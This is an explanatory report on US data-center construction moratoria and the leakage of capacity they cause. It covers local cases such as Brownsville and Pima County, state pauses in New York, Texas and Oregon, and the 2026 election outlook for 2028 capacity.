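# How Data-Center and Compute Restrictions Are Avoided by Building Elsewhere, and What Can Be Done About It

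## What a construction halt covers and how capacity escapes it

A data center is one or more buildings that house computers and their power and cooling equipment. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made data centers larger and more numerous. They used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of world demand. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that they will use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030.

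A construction halt, or moratorium, is a temporary or permanent legal stop on new data centers, usually a freeze on applications, permits or grid connections. Many governments have imposed one. In August 2026, Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited a count of over 530 laws passed by American local governments to ban or restrict data centers.

A halt applies only within the territory of the government that imposes it (the covered jurisdiction), so a developer who cannot build there may still build elsewhere. Leakage is the capacity that companies build or use outside the covered jurisdiction because a restriction blocked it inside. Capacity means the electrical power a data center can draw, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* acknowledges that city and county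 halts may push building into an adjacent area with weaker protections, and partly for that reason recommends halts that cover larger territories. The amount of leakage depends largely on which part of a data center is hardest to get, and how much it matters depends on what the government wanted from the halt.

### The parts of a data center

The land and the building shell stay where they are, and so do the cooling plant, the backup generators and the substation that ties the site to the grid. The chips can move. They arrive in cabinets called racks. A standard rack from the chip designer Nvidia holds 72 AI chips, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.)

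Most of the cost of a large data center is computing hardware, which can be moved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost of a large American site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Hyperscalers, the companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large data centers, usually order servers only months before a site opens, according to Bu Shuqing's *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, a summary of a Bloomberg column. A halt at the application stage therefore stops a project before the owner has spent most of the money.

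Chips lose value quickly, so an owner who already has them may accept a worse site that opens sooner. In a cost model of a 1 GW site, Epoch AI set the yearly cost of servers at 24% of their purchase price and that of the building at 13%.

Power is the hardest part to replace. According to Qu and colleagues, a very large data center takes one to two years to bring into service, while a new transmission line takes four to eight. Computing work can be sent elsewhere over optical fibre using little energy, which the same paper puts at about 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte. Most of this work also doesn't need to be near users, since a language model takes far longer to write an answer than the signal takes to cross the globe.

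AI companies use the chips for training and inference. Training builds a model in a long computing run, during which a very large number of chips work on one problem and constantly exchange results. xAI trained its Grok 4 model on the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Inference runs the finished model to answer users, and because each request is a separate small job, an operator can spread the requests over many smaller sites. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected companies to keep each training run inside a single data center for about two more years, because links between distant sites add points of failure, though it called this far from certain. A training run therefore needs one very large supply of power, but that supply can be almost anywhere. Halts that apply only above a certain size probably restrict training more than inference.

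### The legal forms of a halt

To stop a data center, an official has to refuse or delay a particular approval, so a halt covers only the projects that need that approval.

A local government can stop taking data-center applications. Covington, Georgia, did this from January until 4 July 2026, according to the tracker *Georgia Moratoria*. Cobb County, also in Georgia, has a freeze on new permit applications that applies only in its unincorporated area, so the cities inside the county keep their own rules.

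A halt on zoning and building approvals can cover more. DeKalb County, also in Georgia, adopted a 100-day pause in June 2025 that covered rezonings, special land use permits, land disturbance permits, building permits, business licences and certificates of occupancy. It did not apply to data centers already operating lawfully. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*, which describes the DeKalb resolution, adds that state law nearly always requires local halts to last for a fixed, limited time, often one year at most. Developers who already hold an approval may also claim a right to proceed. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes one developer that has sued Chatham County, North Carolina, arguing that it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW site in reliance on a county zoning permit.

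States can use environmental permits instead. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an order on 14 July 2026 that pauses discretionary permits from the state's environmental agency for any data center able to use 50 MW or more. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), projects may continue if they need only local approvals or if their state applications were complete before that date.

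The Texas halt applies to grid connections. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that on 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott directed state regulators and ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, to audit all data center projects seeking a connection before letting any more advance. Projects that supply their own power do not need the connection, and TechSpot reported that they are exempt. Texas Standard's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a pause on data center approvals* notes that El Paso and parts of East Texas and the Panhandle are outside the ERCOT grid.

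A water utility can restrict data centers by refusing them service. In April 2026, the utility that serves Ypsilanti, Michigan, voted to stop new water and sewer connections for data centers for at least 12 months. The suspension includes capacity reservations, infrastructure commitments and preliminary approvals, according to the Eastern Echo's *YCUA passes 12-month moratorium on water and sewage services for data centers* (2026). The University of Michigan plans a $1.2 billion data center in the surrounding township. As a public university, it is exempt from local zoning, so the township had no approval to withhold. But the project could use up to 500,000 gallons of water a day. The township had requested the utility's ban, Michigan Public reported in *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers* (2026).

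Size limits narrow the coverage further. In June 2026 the Rockefeller Institute, a policy research body in New York, listed halt bills from 14 American states. Virginia's would have applied to data centers of 1 MW or more, while those of Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin started at 100 MW. A bill with a megawatt threshold also has to specify whether it counts the power of the whole facility or only of the servers, because the facility typically draws about 1.3 times as much. Most of the bills concerned new construction or its permits, but Wisconsin's would have barred data centers from operating until they met certain conditions.

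Each of these approvals applies to a specific place, so a halt based on them does not cover chips the developer has ordered, the company itself, or computing work sent over a network to another country.

### Four responses

A company that loses a site may wait, sue or give up the project. If it still wants the computing power, or compute, it has four main ways to respond.

A developer blocked by a local halt can build in the next town or county. This disrupts its plans least, since the new site may use the same regional grid and workforce. Building in another state or country means using a different grid, getting new permits and starting construction again. The large American sites that Epoch AI tracked took, or were due to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW.

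Renting compute abroad can be quicker, because the buildings and chips may already be running. The customer uses the chips over a network, which is called remote access, so no chip crosses a border. Chinese AI firms do this with chips they cannot freely import.

Finally, the company can change its place of registration, its headquarters or its ownership. This does not help it avoid a halt that applies to land, because a foreign developer needs the same building permit as a domestic one. Such a change matters when the law has an operator-based rule, which binds a company because of its nationality or ownership, wherever its data centers are.

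### Three aims

Governments impose halts for different reasons. Some want to protect a community from noise, water use and loss of land. Others want to limit a region's power use. New York's order cites nearly 12 GW of data center requests waiting for grid connections and states that households should not pay for the upgrades. A third aim is to slow AI development, as in the federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, which would stop construction until Congress passes laws to protect against AI's dangers.

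Moving a project can defeat one of these aims and leave another intact. In May 2026, Lysander, a town near Syracuse, New York, adopted a six-month halt while residents were opposing a planned 300 MW data center. If the developer moved the whole project to the next town, Lysander would get most of what it wanted, but its neighbour would have the data center. Lysander's residents might still pay for grid upgrades, because the AI Now Institute notes that a new data center can raise bills across a utility's whole service region. The New York grid would still carry the same 300 MW, so the halt would not help a state that wanted to limit power use.

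If the developer went to Quebec instead, the New York grid would also avoid the load. For someone who wanted to slow AI, Quebec would differ little from the next town, because the same chips would train the same models, perhaps a year or two later. Renting 300 MW of foreign capacity would likewise spare both Lysander and the New York grid while the AI work continued. A town council can count complete relocation as a complete success, but a legislator worried about AI would have gained only some delay.

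### The leakage rate

The leakage rate expresses relocation as a fraction:

**leakage rate = capacity added elsewhere because of the restriction ÷ capacity the restriction prevented at home**

In an invented example, a country halts construction, blocking 10 GW that would otherwise have opened immediately. Companies build 7 GW of it abroad, 18 months late, and never build the other 3 GW. The leakage rate is 7 ÷ 10, or 70%. For the first 18 months the world lacks all 10 GW, a loss of 10 × 1.5 = 15 GW-years (a GW-year is one gigawatt available for one year). After that, the lasting loss is 3 GW.

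Taken alone, the 70% leakage rate understates how much such a halt reduces capacity in its early years. Over five years, the blocked sites would have supplied 50 GW-years. The replacements supply 7 GW for 3.5 years, or 24.5 GW-years, so the halt removes 25.5 GW-years, or 51% of the blocked supply. Over ten years the share removed falls to about 40%, and over longer periods it keeps falling towards 30%. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how a government uses the time.

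Both the numerator and the denominator of the leakage rate are hard to measure. Before the halt, companies might already have planned 2 of the 7 GW that later opened abroad, in which case only 5 GW would count and the rate would drop to 50%. The blocked capacity is just as uncertain, because developers propose far more than they build. Goldman Sachs, as quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, estimates that only half of planned data center capacity may materialise in the near term. If companies would have completed only 8 of the 10 blocked gigawatts, 7 GW abroad would mean a leakage rate of 87.5%. Renting complicates the count further. A firm that rents chips already running abroad escapes the halt, but it displaces another customer and adds nothing to the world's capacity unless its payments lead the owner to build more.

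### Why the scarce input matters

A data center needs both chips and a powered site, so whichever is scarcer limits how much the industry can run. Two more invented cases show the effect. In the first, there are enough chips for 30 GW and powered sites for 40 GW. A halt that removes 10 GW of sites still leaves enough for every chip, so the displaced chips move to other sites and leakage is 100%. In the second, there are enough chips for 40 GW but powered sites for only 30 GW, all of them full. A halt on 10 GW leaves 20 GW of sites, and none has room for the displaced chips. Leakage is zero at first and rises only as someone brings new power into service.

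Industry evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether chips or power limit new computing capacity. Early in the year, C.C. Wei, chief executive of the chip manufacturer TSMC, said the shortage was of chips, not power, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* likewise identified manufacturing capacity for processors and memory as the limit on what hyperscalers could deploy. By October, Morgan Stanley had concluded that the industry was making more chips than it had places to put them. The Tribune's *AI race may depend more on access to power, infrastructure* reports the bank's estimate that the United States will be 32 GW short of the power developers need through 2028, a shortfall of about a third. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) describes Amazon storing new chips in warehouses until it could power them. These accounts need not conflict, because the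 bottleneck can shift within months, so a halt adopted in January might push more capacity elsewhere than the same halt adopted in October.

The United States can run short of powered sites while other countries still have them. Morgan Stanley's analysts think 14 GW of demand from American hyperscalers could shift to Asia through 2030, although the bank says foreign expansion will not solve the American power problem. Qu and colleagues are more optimistic about relocation. In their simulations, placing data centers where power is plentiful brings more than 95% of the capacity stuck in grid queues into service in 2030, with Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula as favoured destinations. Their model chooses all the sites together to keep total cost down, which competing companies cannot do, so the result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. If it is even partly right,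 most of the capacity that escaped an American halt during a domestic power shortage would go abroad, and no faster than those countries could open new sites.

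## American cities and counties: halts that end at the local boundary

Cities, townships and counties impose most American halts, so a developer may be able to avoid one by moving only a few miles. Few have needed to, however, because most projects already had their permits when the halt began.

### How much capacity the halts delay

As of September 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tracked more than 400 local restrictions on data centers in 17 states, including a few permanent zoning bans. Its analysts, helped by AI research agents, compared each restriction in force with the records of thousands of projects. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026), they found about 20 GW of data centers in areas with local halts and expected the halts to delay about 1.5 GW, or 7.5%. New York's statewide pause added another 0.8 GW.

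SemiAnalysis expects the United States to open data centers with 38 GW of server power in 2027, more than twice the 2026 figure. Buildings for 22 GW are already under construction. Most of the other 16 GW has financing, and site work is under way. The firm concludes that halts could delay the national buildout only if they became much stricter and more widespread.

SemiAnalysis sells this kind of information, and its product description, *Datacenter Industry Model*, lists hyperscalers, chip companies and large investors among its clients. Many of them would welcome news that construction is on schedule, but they also pay for accurate forecasts. The firm tracks more than 5,000 data centers through property records, public-records requests and satellite images, so its audit deserves some weight, but outsiders can't easily check the judgements behind the 1.5 GW figure.

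SynMax, which also sells satellite data, found less progress. It reported that developers had not cleared any land for 39% of the capacity due in 2027, or roughly 14 GW. Those figures imply a total of about 36 GW, with work started on 22 GW, the same amount that SemiAnalysis lists as under construction. The two firms differ over the remainder. A new halt would affect that capacity most, because a developer who hasn't broken ground is more likely to need another permit.

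Counts by other groups measure different things. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, found 20 projects worth about $96 billion blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Lawsuits and zoning denials can also stop a project, so this total covers much more than halts. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) counted at least 222 local moratoria in 30 states by April 2026, but included those on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage. The investment newsletter Interconnected counted 55 active data center moratoria in April and 183 by early August.

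The number of halts is a poor measure of delay. Michigan has 45 enacted halts, but SemiAnalysis found that they affected practically none of the capacity planned there. Ordinary permitting can also hold up a developer without any moratorium. The Week noted in October that a Microsoft project in the state faces an uncertain future because of local permitting delays.

### Why most projects escape

SemiAnalysis's reasoning comes down to six conditions. A halt delays a project only if all of them hold:

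1. The halt is in force, and not merely a proposal.
2. It applies to the parcel of land on which the developer wants to build.
3. It covers that type of facility, and the developer cannot work around it.
4. The developer still needs an approval that the halt withholds.
5. The halt is still running when the developer needs that approval.
6. Nothing else, such as a lawsuit or late equipment, already holds the project up for as long.

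A six-month halt does not delay a project if the developer wasn't going to apply for a permit until month eight. Even a project with an application due in month two may lose no time if its electrical equipment won't arrive for two years.

The fourth condition excludes any project that is fully permitted or under construction, because halts don't normally revoke approvals. Google did not have to move a campus in Michigan to escape the halts, because it is on industrial land that was already zoned for data processing.

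A data center can be built despite a halt because it already had approval or because it relocated, but only relocation counts as leakage. If local halts cover 20 GW and delay 1.5 GW, the other 18.5 GW was never blocked, so it belongs in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the leakage rate. The escape rate can therefore be high even when the leakage rate is zero. A neighbour's cooperation would have made no difference to most of these projects, but an earlier halt might have.

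Local governments can sometimes restrict a project already in progress. In June 2026, Imperial County, California, froze approvals for all data center projects for 45 days. The freeze covered a complex that could use more power than the entire county did in 2024. Its developer, Sebastian Rucci, said his company would challenge the decision in court, according to KPBS's *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium* (2026).

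### Brownsville: the boundary moved

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, is building a $24 billion data center and gas-fired power plant on 444 acres near the port of Brownsville, Texas. Until the summer of 2026 this land was inside the city limits.

Brownsville began work on a halt in July, after a company applied to put a data center in a former Walmart and then withdrew. According to Garcia, in *Starbase says Boca Chica beach not part of potential SpaceX land deal*, the city was close to advancing the measure when SpaceX asked it to release the 444 acres. The city commissioners agreed unanimously on 29 August. In return, SpaceX would spend up to $220 million on water and wastewater projects.

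SpaceX vice president Sheila McCorkle told the commissioners that the company would otherwise look at land near its other facilities, according to FOX 7 Austin's *SpaceX pledges up to $220M for Brownsville water projects after land de-annexation*. She also said SpaceX could build infrastructure faster and more cheaply outside the city's jurisdiction, as Common Dreams' *World's Richest Person Elon Musk Seeks Corporate Welfare for Texas Data Center* reported. The neighbouring city of Starbase then annexed the land. SpaceX employees had petitioned to create Starbase, and two of its three commissioners work for the company.

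Brownsville adopted its 90-day halt on 4 November. It applies in the city and in its extraterritorial jurisdiction, a belt of land outside the limits where a Texas city keeps some powers. The belt includes only unincorporated land, so the halt might still have applied to the site Starbase annexed if Brownsville had released it and no other city had taken it. Tamez-Robledo reports in *Brownsville moratorium on ‘high-intensity data processing facilities’ now in effect* that no data center applications were pending in the city when the halt began.

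The leakage rate doesn't describe this case well, because SpaceX left Brownsville's jurisdiction without moving its site, and before there was a halt to block it. People living nearby will have much the same noise and exhaust as under the old boundary. But Brownsville's commissioners chose to allow this. If they had refused, SpaceX would have had to decide whether to wait or go elsewhere.

SpaceX later made a similar threat over taxes. It asked Cameron County, which contains both cities, for a ten-year property tax exemption and warned that without it some investment would go outside the county. On 17 November the county commissioners voted 3–2 against holding a hearing on the request, according to Freedom Bunker's *Texas County Kills SpaceX Tax Break* (2026). Commissioner David Garza calculated that the exemption would cost $48 million per permanent job, but he divided the project's entire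 $24 billion cost by 500 jobs instead of using the lost tax. Because construction had already begun, SpaceX could more easily move later phases elsewhere than abandon the current one.

Box Elder County, Utah, also gave up control of a site before adopting a halt. In May 2026 its commissioners gave a state development authority land-use control for 50 years over the proposed Stratos data center campus, which could cover about 20,000 acres. In June they halted new data centers on the county's unincorporated land for 180 days. Utah Public Radio's *Box Elder County passes moratorium on future data centers* (2026) reported that the halt does not apply to Stratos. At a public meeting, one resident asked why the county had not adopted the halt first.

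### Project Blue: a second government with authority

Project Blue is a large data center planned near Tucson, Arizona. In 2025, Tucson refused to annex the site. The developer continued on the same site under Pima County, whose supervisors had already rezoned the land. The county completed the land sale on 24 December 2025. Tucson was still fighting the project and petitioned for a rehearing of its energy agreement, according to ABC15's *Two Southern Arizona data centers move forward*.

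On 22 September 2026, Pima County's supervisors voted 3–2 to pause new data centers in unincorporated areas for 120 days. The draft exempted developers who already held a permit. After more than an hour of private legal advice, the board widened the exemption to anyone who had applied for one, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Pima County pauses new data center developments*. The pause does not cover Project Blue. TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026) reports that it also does not cover Project Gravel, a proposed eight-building site near Sahuarita.

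The pause still matters because, without it, a developer could build in some of the county's industrial zones with no public hearing or vote by the supervisors. The draft rules would allow large data centers in only one zone, which covers about 2.3% of the county's land, and would require two hearings and the supervisors' approval, according to KJZZ's *Pima County hears public input on proposed data center rules* (2026). The supervisors expected to vote on the rules in December, before the pause ends on 20 January 2027. Even strict permanent rules would not affect Project Blue, because the county has already approved it.

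Other local governments in the area want data centers. Shortly after the Project Blue land sale, the town of Marana, northwest of Tucson, approved rezoning about 600 acres for another data center. Mayor Jon Post said the town could not be one that "ignores opportunities". Project Blue was still going ahead, so the Marana site did not replace it.

### NorthPoint: a delay without a move

NorthPoint Development wants to build 15 data center buildings on nearly 1,300 acres in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania. The township refused to approve the project, called Hazelnut, in November 2025. A county judge later agreed that the project needed a special exception, which is permission that the township's zoning hearing board can grant for certain uses after a hearing.

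On 8 June 2026, before NorthPoint had applied for the exception, the township supervisors declared parts of their zoning ordinance invalid because it had no specific rules for data centers. This gave them 180 days to write them, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Hazle Township Made Concentrated Power Wait*. No new application could go ahead in the meantime.

All six conditions held. The township acted while NorthPoint still needed a local approval, and the halt covered both NorthPoint's land and its type of facility. SemiAnalysis concluded that the halt had pushed that approval into 2027. NorthPoint is still pursuing the project at the same site, so the halt has caused a delay but no known leakage.

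A developer may lose less by waiting out a six-month pause than by moving. If it leaves, it gives up its work on land, engineering and power, and may wait years for another grid connection. Moving could become the better choice if the new rules excluded the project or if the township kept extending the pause.

### Projects that never appear in the records

An audit of known projects leaves out developers who never applied because of a county's halt. Archie Hall of The Economist, whose reporting trip included Michigan and Ohio, thought deterring new projects was the bigger risk. He guessed that this would change where companies build more than how much. Such a shift would be leakage, but nobody has measured it.

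Valerie Lane, a planning commissioner in Pima County, said that if Tucson and the county adopt strict rules and a neighbouring county stays lax, developers will target the lax county, according to KGUN's *Pima County writing zoning rules for data centers*. She supports similar rules across the region.

Local halts can also prompt developers to apply sooner. Arizona stopped accepting new applicants for its data center sales-tax exemption on 1 July 2026. In the two or three weeks before that, nearly as many applications arrived as in the previous 13 years, Supervisor Jen Allen said in Arizona Daily Star's *County to revisit data center NDA policies, environmental reviews*. The same could happen when a council debates a building halt for months before adopting it, especially if applying is enough to exempt a project from the halt, as it is in Pima County.

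Developers may find it harder to find a neighbouring town or county willing to host them. On 3 November 2026, American voters refused to loosen restrictions on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to ABC Color's *Texas dice no a las exenciones fiscales que pide Elon Musk* (2026). These votes took place where the issue had already reached the ballot, so they are weak evidence about towns that want the tax revenue. A developer needs only one suitable site with power, and Marana's council approved its rezoning without a dissenting vote.

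### The legal limits

A local government has only the powers its state allows. In about 31 states, courts apply some form of Dillon's Rule, under which a locality may do only what the state has authorised, expressly or by clear implication. Home rule gives a locality broader authority over its own affairs. Many states combine the two, with home rule for cities and tighter limits on counties or townships. Bommarito surveyed all 50 states and found 13 with statutes that expressly allow local moratoria and two, Pennsylvania and Virginia, that prohibit them.

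The Pennsylvania prohibition helps explain why Hazle Township's supervisors used a procedure for correcting a defective ordinance instead of declaring a moratorium. The procedure had the same effect for 180 days. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data center market, concluded that it could not lawfully freeze applications. It took the slower route of requiring a special exception for each data center, having previously allowed them by right, meaning without a discretionary approval.

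State law can also override, or preempt, a local halt on a particular subject. In June 2026 a developer sued Eagan, Minnesota, over its moratorium on large electrical service, arguing that the state had given its utility commission authority over electricity demand, according to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026).

Another objection to permanent bans is that courts in many places do not let a municipality exclude a lawful land use altogether. Legal 500 calls an outright ban on data centers almost certain to fail, though that may be too confident. Monterey Park, California, has adopted a permanent ban, and Brownsville's city attorney told commissioners that they could do the same unless a new state law prevented it. There are still too few court decisions on data centers to settle the point.

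A temporary halt is safer if it is short and the locality uses the time to write rules. Texas law allows Brownsville 90 days and one extension of the same length. Many courts will not let a council suspend a zoning ordinance by resolution, a less formal act. Bommarito found that 59% of the 348 moratorium texts he analysed did not define the use they restricted, which makes it easier to dispute whether they cover a project.

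Developers have stronger legal claims against a halt the more they have spent on a project. They may argue that they have a vested right to finish, or that the halt has taken their property without compensation. In some states, owning the land and holding a permit is not enough for a takings claim, but physical construction can be. This is why so many halts exempt projects with approvals, and why a council that acts late may have little left to stop. The rules also leave councils unsure of their legal position. The Goldwater Institute, an advocacy group, has called Pima County's pause unlawful and demanded that the county rescind it, although the pause exempts even developers with pending applications.

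### What a locality can still do

Neighbouring governments can adopt a halt together, or at least adopt the same rules, which removes the nearest alternative sites and makes relocation more expensive. This requires agreement among places that may compete for the same tax revenue, and even within Pima County, the board barely reached agreement. Separate local decisions in Georgia and Michigan have produced something similar without a formal agreement. By April 2026, at least 24 Georgia jurisdictions and 34 Michigan communities had enacted data center halts, but they are scattered among others that have none.

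A utility that serves several municipalities can restrict data centers across a wider area with a single vote. Legal 500 describes one water and sewer authority that suspended service to data centers at the unanimous request of the municipalities that had created it. Ypsilanti's utility took the same step. A utility's service area need not follow city limits, so redrawing a city boundary may not take a developer's site out of that area. Legal 500 warns that such an authority probably has no more power to impose a halt than the municipalities that created it, because they cannot delegate a power they lack.

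Withholding utility service works only if the developer needs it. Air cooling reduces a data center's need for water, though it often takes more energy. Texas Border Business' *SpaceX Begins Environmental Cleanup on 444 Acres Near Port of Brownsville* reports that SpaceX plans to generate its own electricity there and that the land had no city utility service before the boundary change. Water may still give Brownsville some leverage. McCorkle said the land agreement did not guarantee SpaceX any supply from the city's utility and the company would wait in line like other customers.

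Local officials can also ask the state to adopt its own halt or give them more authority. Brownsville's city attorney advised commissioners to ask the newly elected legislature for more power for cities and counties, which Texas had been reducing for more than a decade. A statewide halt would have applied on both sides of the Brownsville–Starbase line, provided it covered a site with its own power plant. But state officials may want the data centers that a town opposes, and they could respond to its appeal by taking away the powers it has.

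## American states: New York, Texas and the halts promised after the 2026 elections

A statewide halt covers every town and county, so a developer can't escape it by moving a few miles or getting a city boundary redrawn. New York, Texas and Oregon each stopped issuing some state approvals in 2026. In November, voters elected a dozen governors who had supported bans or moratoriums, which could close several of the places a blocked developer would go next.

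### New York: an order in force and a stricter bill pending

New York has one data-center measure in force and another awaiting the governor's decision. Governor Hochul's Executive Order No. 62 of 14 July 2026 is in force and applies to data centers of 50 MW or more. The legislature passed the other measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June. WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the act would apply to data centers that use 20 MW, and according to Facilities Dive it would also impose requirements on existing ones. Hochul has until the end of the year to act on the bill and had not done so by 25 November, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026).

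Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) explains that the order withholds only environmental permits, including some that developers had already applied for. CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers* described it as a one-year pause on construction. The order does not expire after a year, but lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes an environmental impact statement, which Hochul expects to take about a year, according to Foley & Lardner. MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year* reports that data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are exempt.

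The capacity at stake is small by national standards. In February, New York had 148 data centers and only six more in planning, according to Pew Research Center figures in Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). The order would probably affect a 500 MW data center that Stream Data Centers wants to build at an industrial park in Genesee County, in western New York.

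Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, warned that a twelve-month pause would encourage companies to invest elsewhere. That is plausible, but the group opposed the pause and made the prediction on the day Hochul signed the order, before any project could have moved.

### Maine and Oregon

In April 2026, Maine's legislature became the first in the country to pass a statewide moratorium. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, so it did not take effect.

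Oregon first froze data center projects on state land. On 9 October it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits until 1 July 2027, according to the SemiAnalysis article *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). The extension greatly widened the freeze, because a developer refused a lease on state land can buy private land but still needs these permits if the site will discharge wastewater or run generators large enough to require an air permit.

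### Texas: two pauses, one of them over

Governor Abbott ordered two separate pauses, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The first came on 3 August, when he ordered a grid audit. ERCOT responded the same day by stopping Batch Zero, its first group study of large power users, and by no longer approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to switch on. The second came on 21 September, when Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits for data centers until ERCOT finished its audit.

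The August freeze exempted projects that supply their own power. The September freeze blocked that way around it, because gas turbines need an air permit from TCEQ. The agency also handles permits for stormwater runoff from construction sites, so the freeze could delay a project before it installed any generators.

TCEQ did not enforce the freeze consistently. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two advocacy groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the governor's order. Some applications had cleared through an automated filing system. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that TCEQ suspended those permits, shut the system down and required paper applications.

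The Houston Chronicle compared agency records and satellite images for 14 projects and found that construction had progressed at at least six of them during the pause. *The data center pause is officially over*, a post on the Texas politics blog Off the Kuff, quotes the newspaper's finding that some developers relied on permits the agency had not suspended, while others had no active permit. The operators said they had complied with the agency's orders, and some said the agency had given them permission to continue. A state that announces a halt without checking construction sites may therefore overestimate how much capacity it has stopped.

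Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned on a moratorium. Ten days later his office told TCEQ to resume issuing permits, although he had said in his September letter to wait until ERCOT "completes its review" and ERCOT had only finished collecting information. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, after an eight-week freeze. One of the first went to SpaceX for its project near Brownsville, according to La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa*.

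The grid pause still appears to be in force. As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no notice or order lifting it. ERCOT must file its reports by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them on 17 December.

Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* overstated the change. The 1,800 projects are requests in ERCOT's queue, about 90% of them for data centers, and most still cannot connect. The requests total 474 GW, although demand on the Texas grid has never gone much above 90 GW. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 GW, from Batch Zero and put only 66 GW in its top tier. A leakage rate for Texas that treated all 474 GW as blocked capacity would be far too low, because developers would never have built most of it.

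### Why Texas matters more than New York

Texas had been the obvious fallback for developers who could not build elsewhere, with its plentiful gas and reputation for light regulation. Barkin and colleagues expect the state to supply close to 30% of the country's new capacity in 2028, or about 18 GW. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated in August that the grid pause alone put 20% of the American pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the second is a share of the national pipeline in August rather than of a single year's additions.

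Leakage from New York depends partly on what Texas decides. If New York halts data-center construction, a developer can build in Texas instead. If Texas also halts it, the developer needs another state with enough power for a very large site, and several such states are considering halts of their own.

A neighbouring state can change its position quickly, as New Mexico did. When four legislators proposed a statewide moratorium in July, colleagues called it "dead on arrival". By December, legislators were drafting an 18-month halt on large new data centers, and Governor-elect Deb Haaland had promised to order a pause on her first day in office, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Nathan Small, who chairs the state House's budget committee, was an early backer of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI near the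 Texas border, but now supports the halt. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the moratorium's original sponsors, suspects that such late supporters will weaken the rules that follow.

Some large markets remain open, including Virginia and Mississippi. Both are important in SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2028, and neither held a state election in November. Musk's company xAI already runs a data center in Mississippi on converted jet engines, so a developer that wants to generate its own power might look there next.

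### The elections and the forecast for 2028

The Associated Press reported that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor in races it had called favoured stronger regulation or restrictions, and that 12 supported bans or moratoriums. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) attributes the count to Data Center Watch, a project of the security consultancy 10a Labs. The count is based on what candidates said they supported. Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, opposed a moratorium until his opponent pressed him on it, and after winning he said he was still discussing what to propose.

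The elections will have little effect on capacity due in 2027, because roughly three quarters of the 33.8 GW that SemiAnalysis expects that year in the 20 largest state markets is already under construction. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States will add 62.2 GW in 2028, and builders have not started most of it. Thirteen states that held elections in November account for 43.5 GW of that 62.2 GW.

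Two days before the vote, Barkin and colleagues calculated how much of this capacity a halt could affect. If a candidate proposing a pause won in every state where one was running, roughly 30 GW of the capacity planned for 2028 would be at risk. If the less restrictive candidate won everywhere, the figure would be 5.7 GW, mostly because both main candidates in Ohio and Oregon wanted a pause.

Hinojosa's victory put the outcome much nearer the higher figure. Texas adds about 18 GW to the 5.7 GW, for a total of nearly 24 GW, not counting any other state where a candidate who wanted a pause won. This total is the capacity in states whose next governor has proposed a halt, and much less of it may be late. If the 7.5% share from SemiAnalysis's September audit of local halts applied here, 1.8 GW would be late. The true figure could well be higher, because most 2028 projects have not broken ground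 and more of them still need permits.

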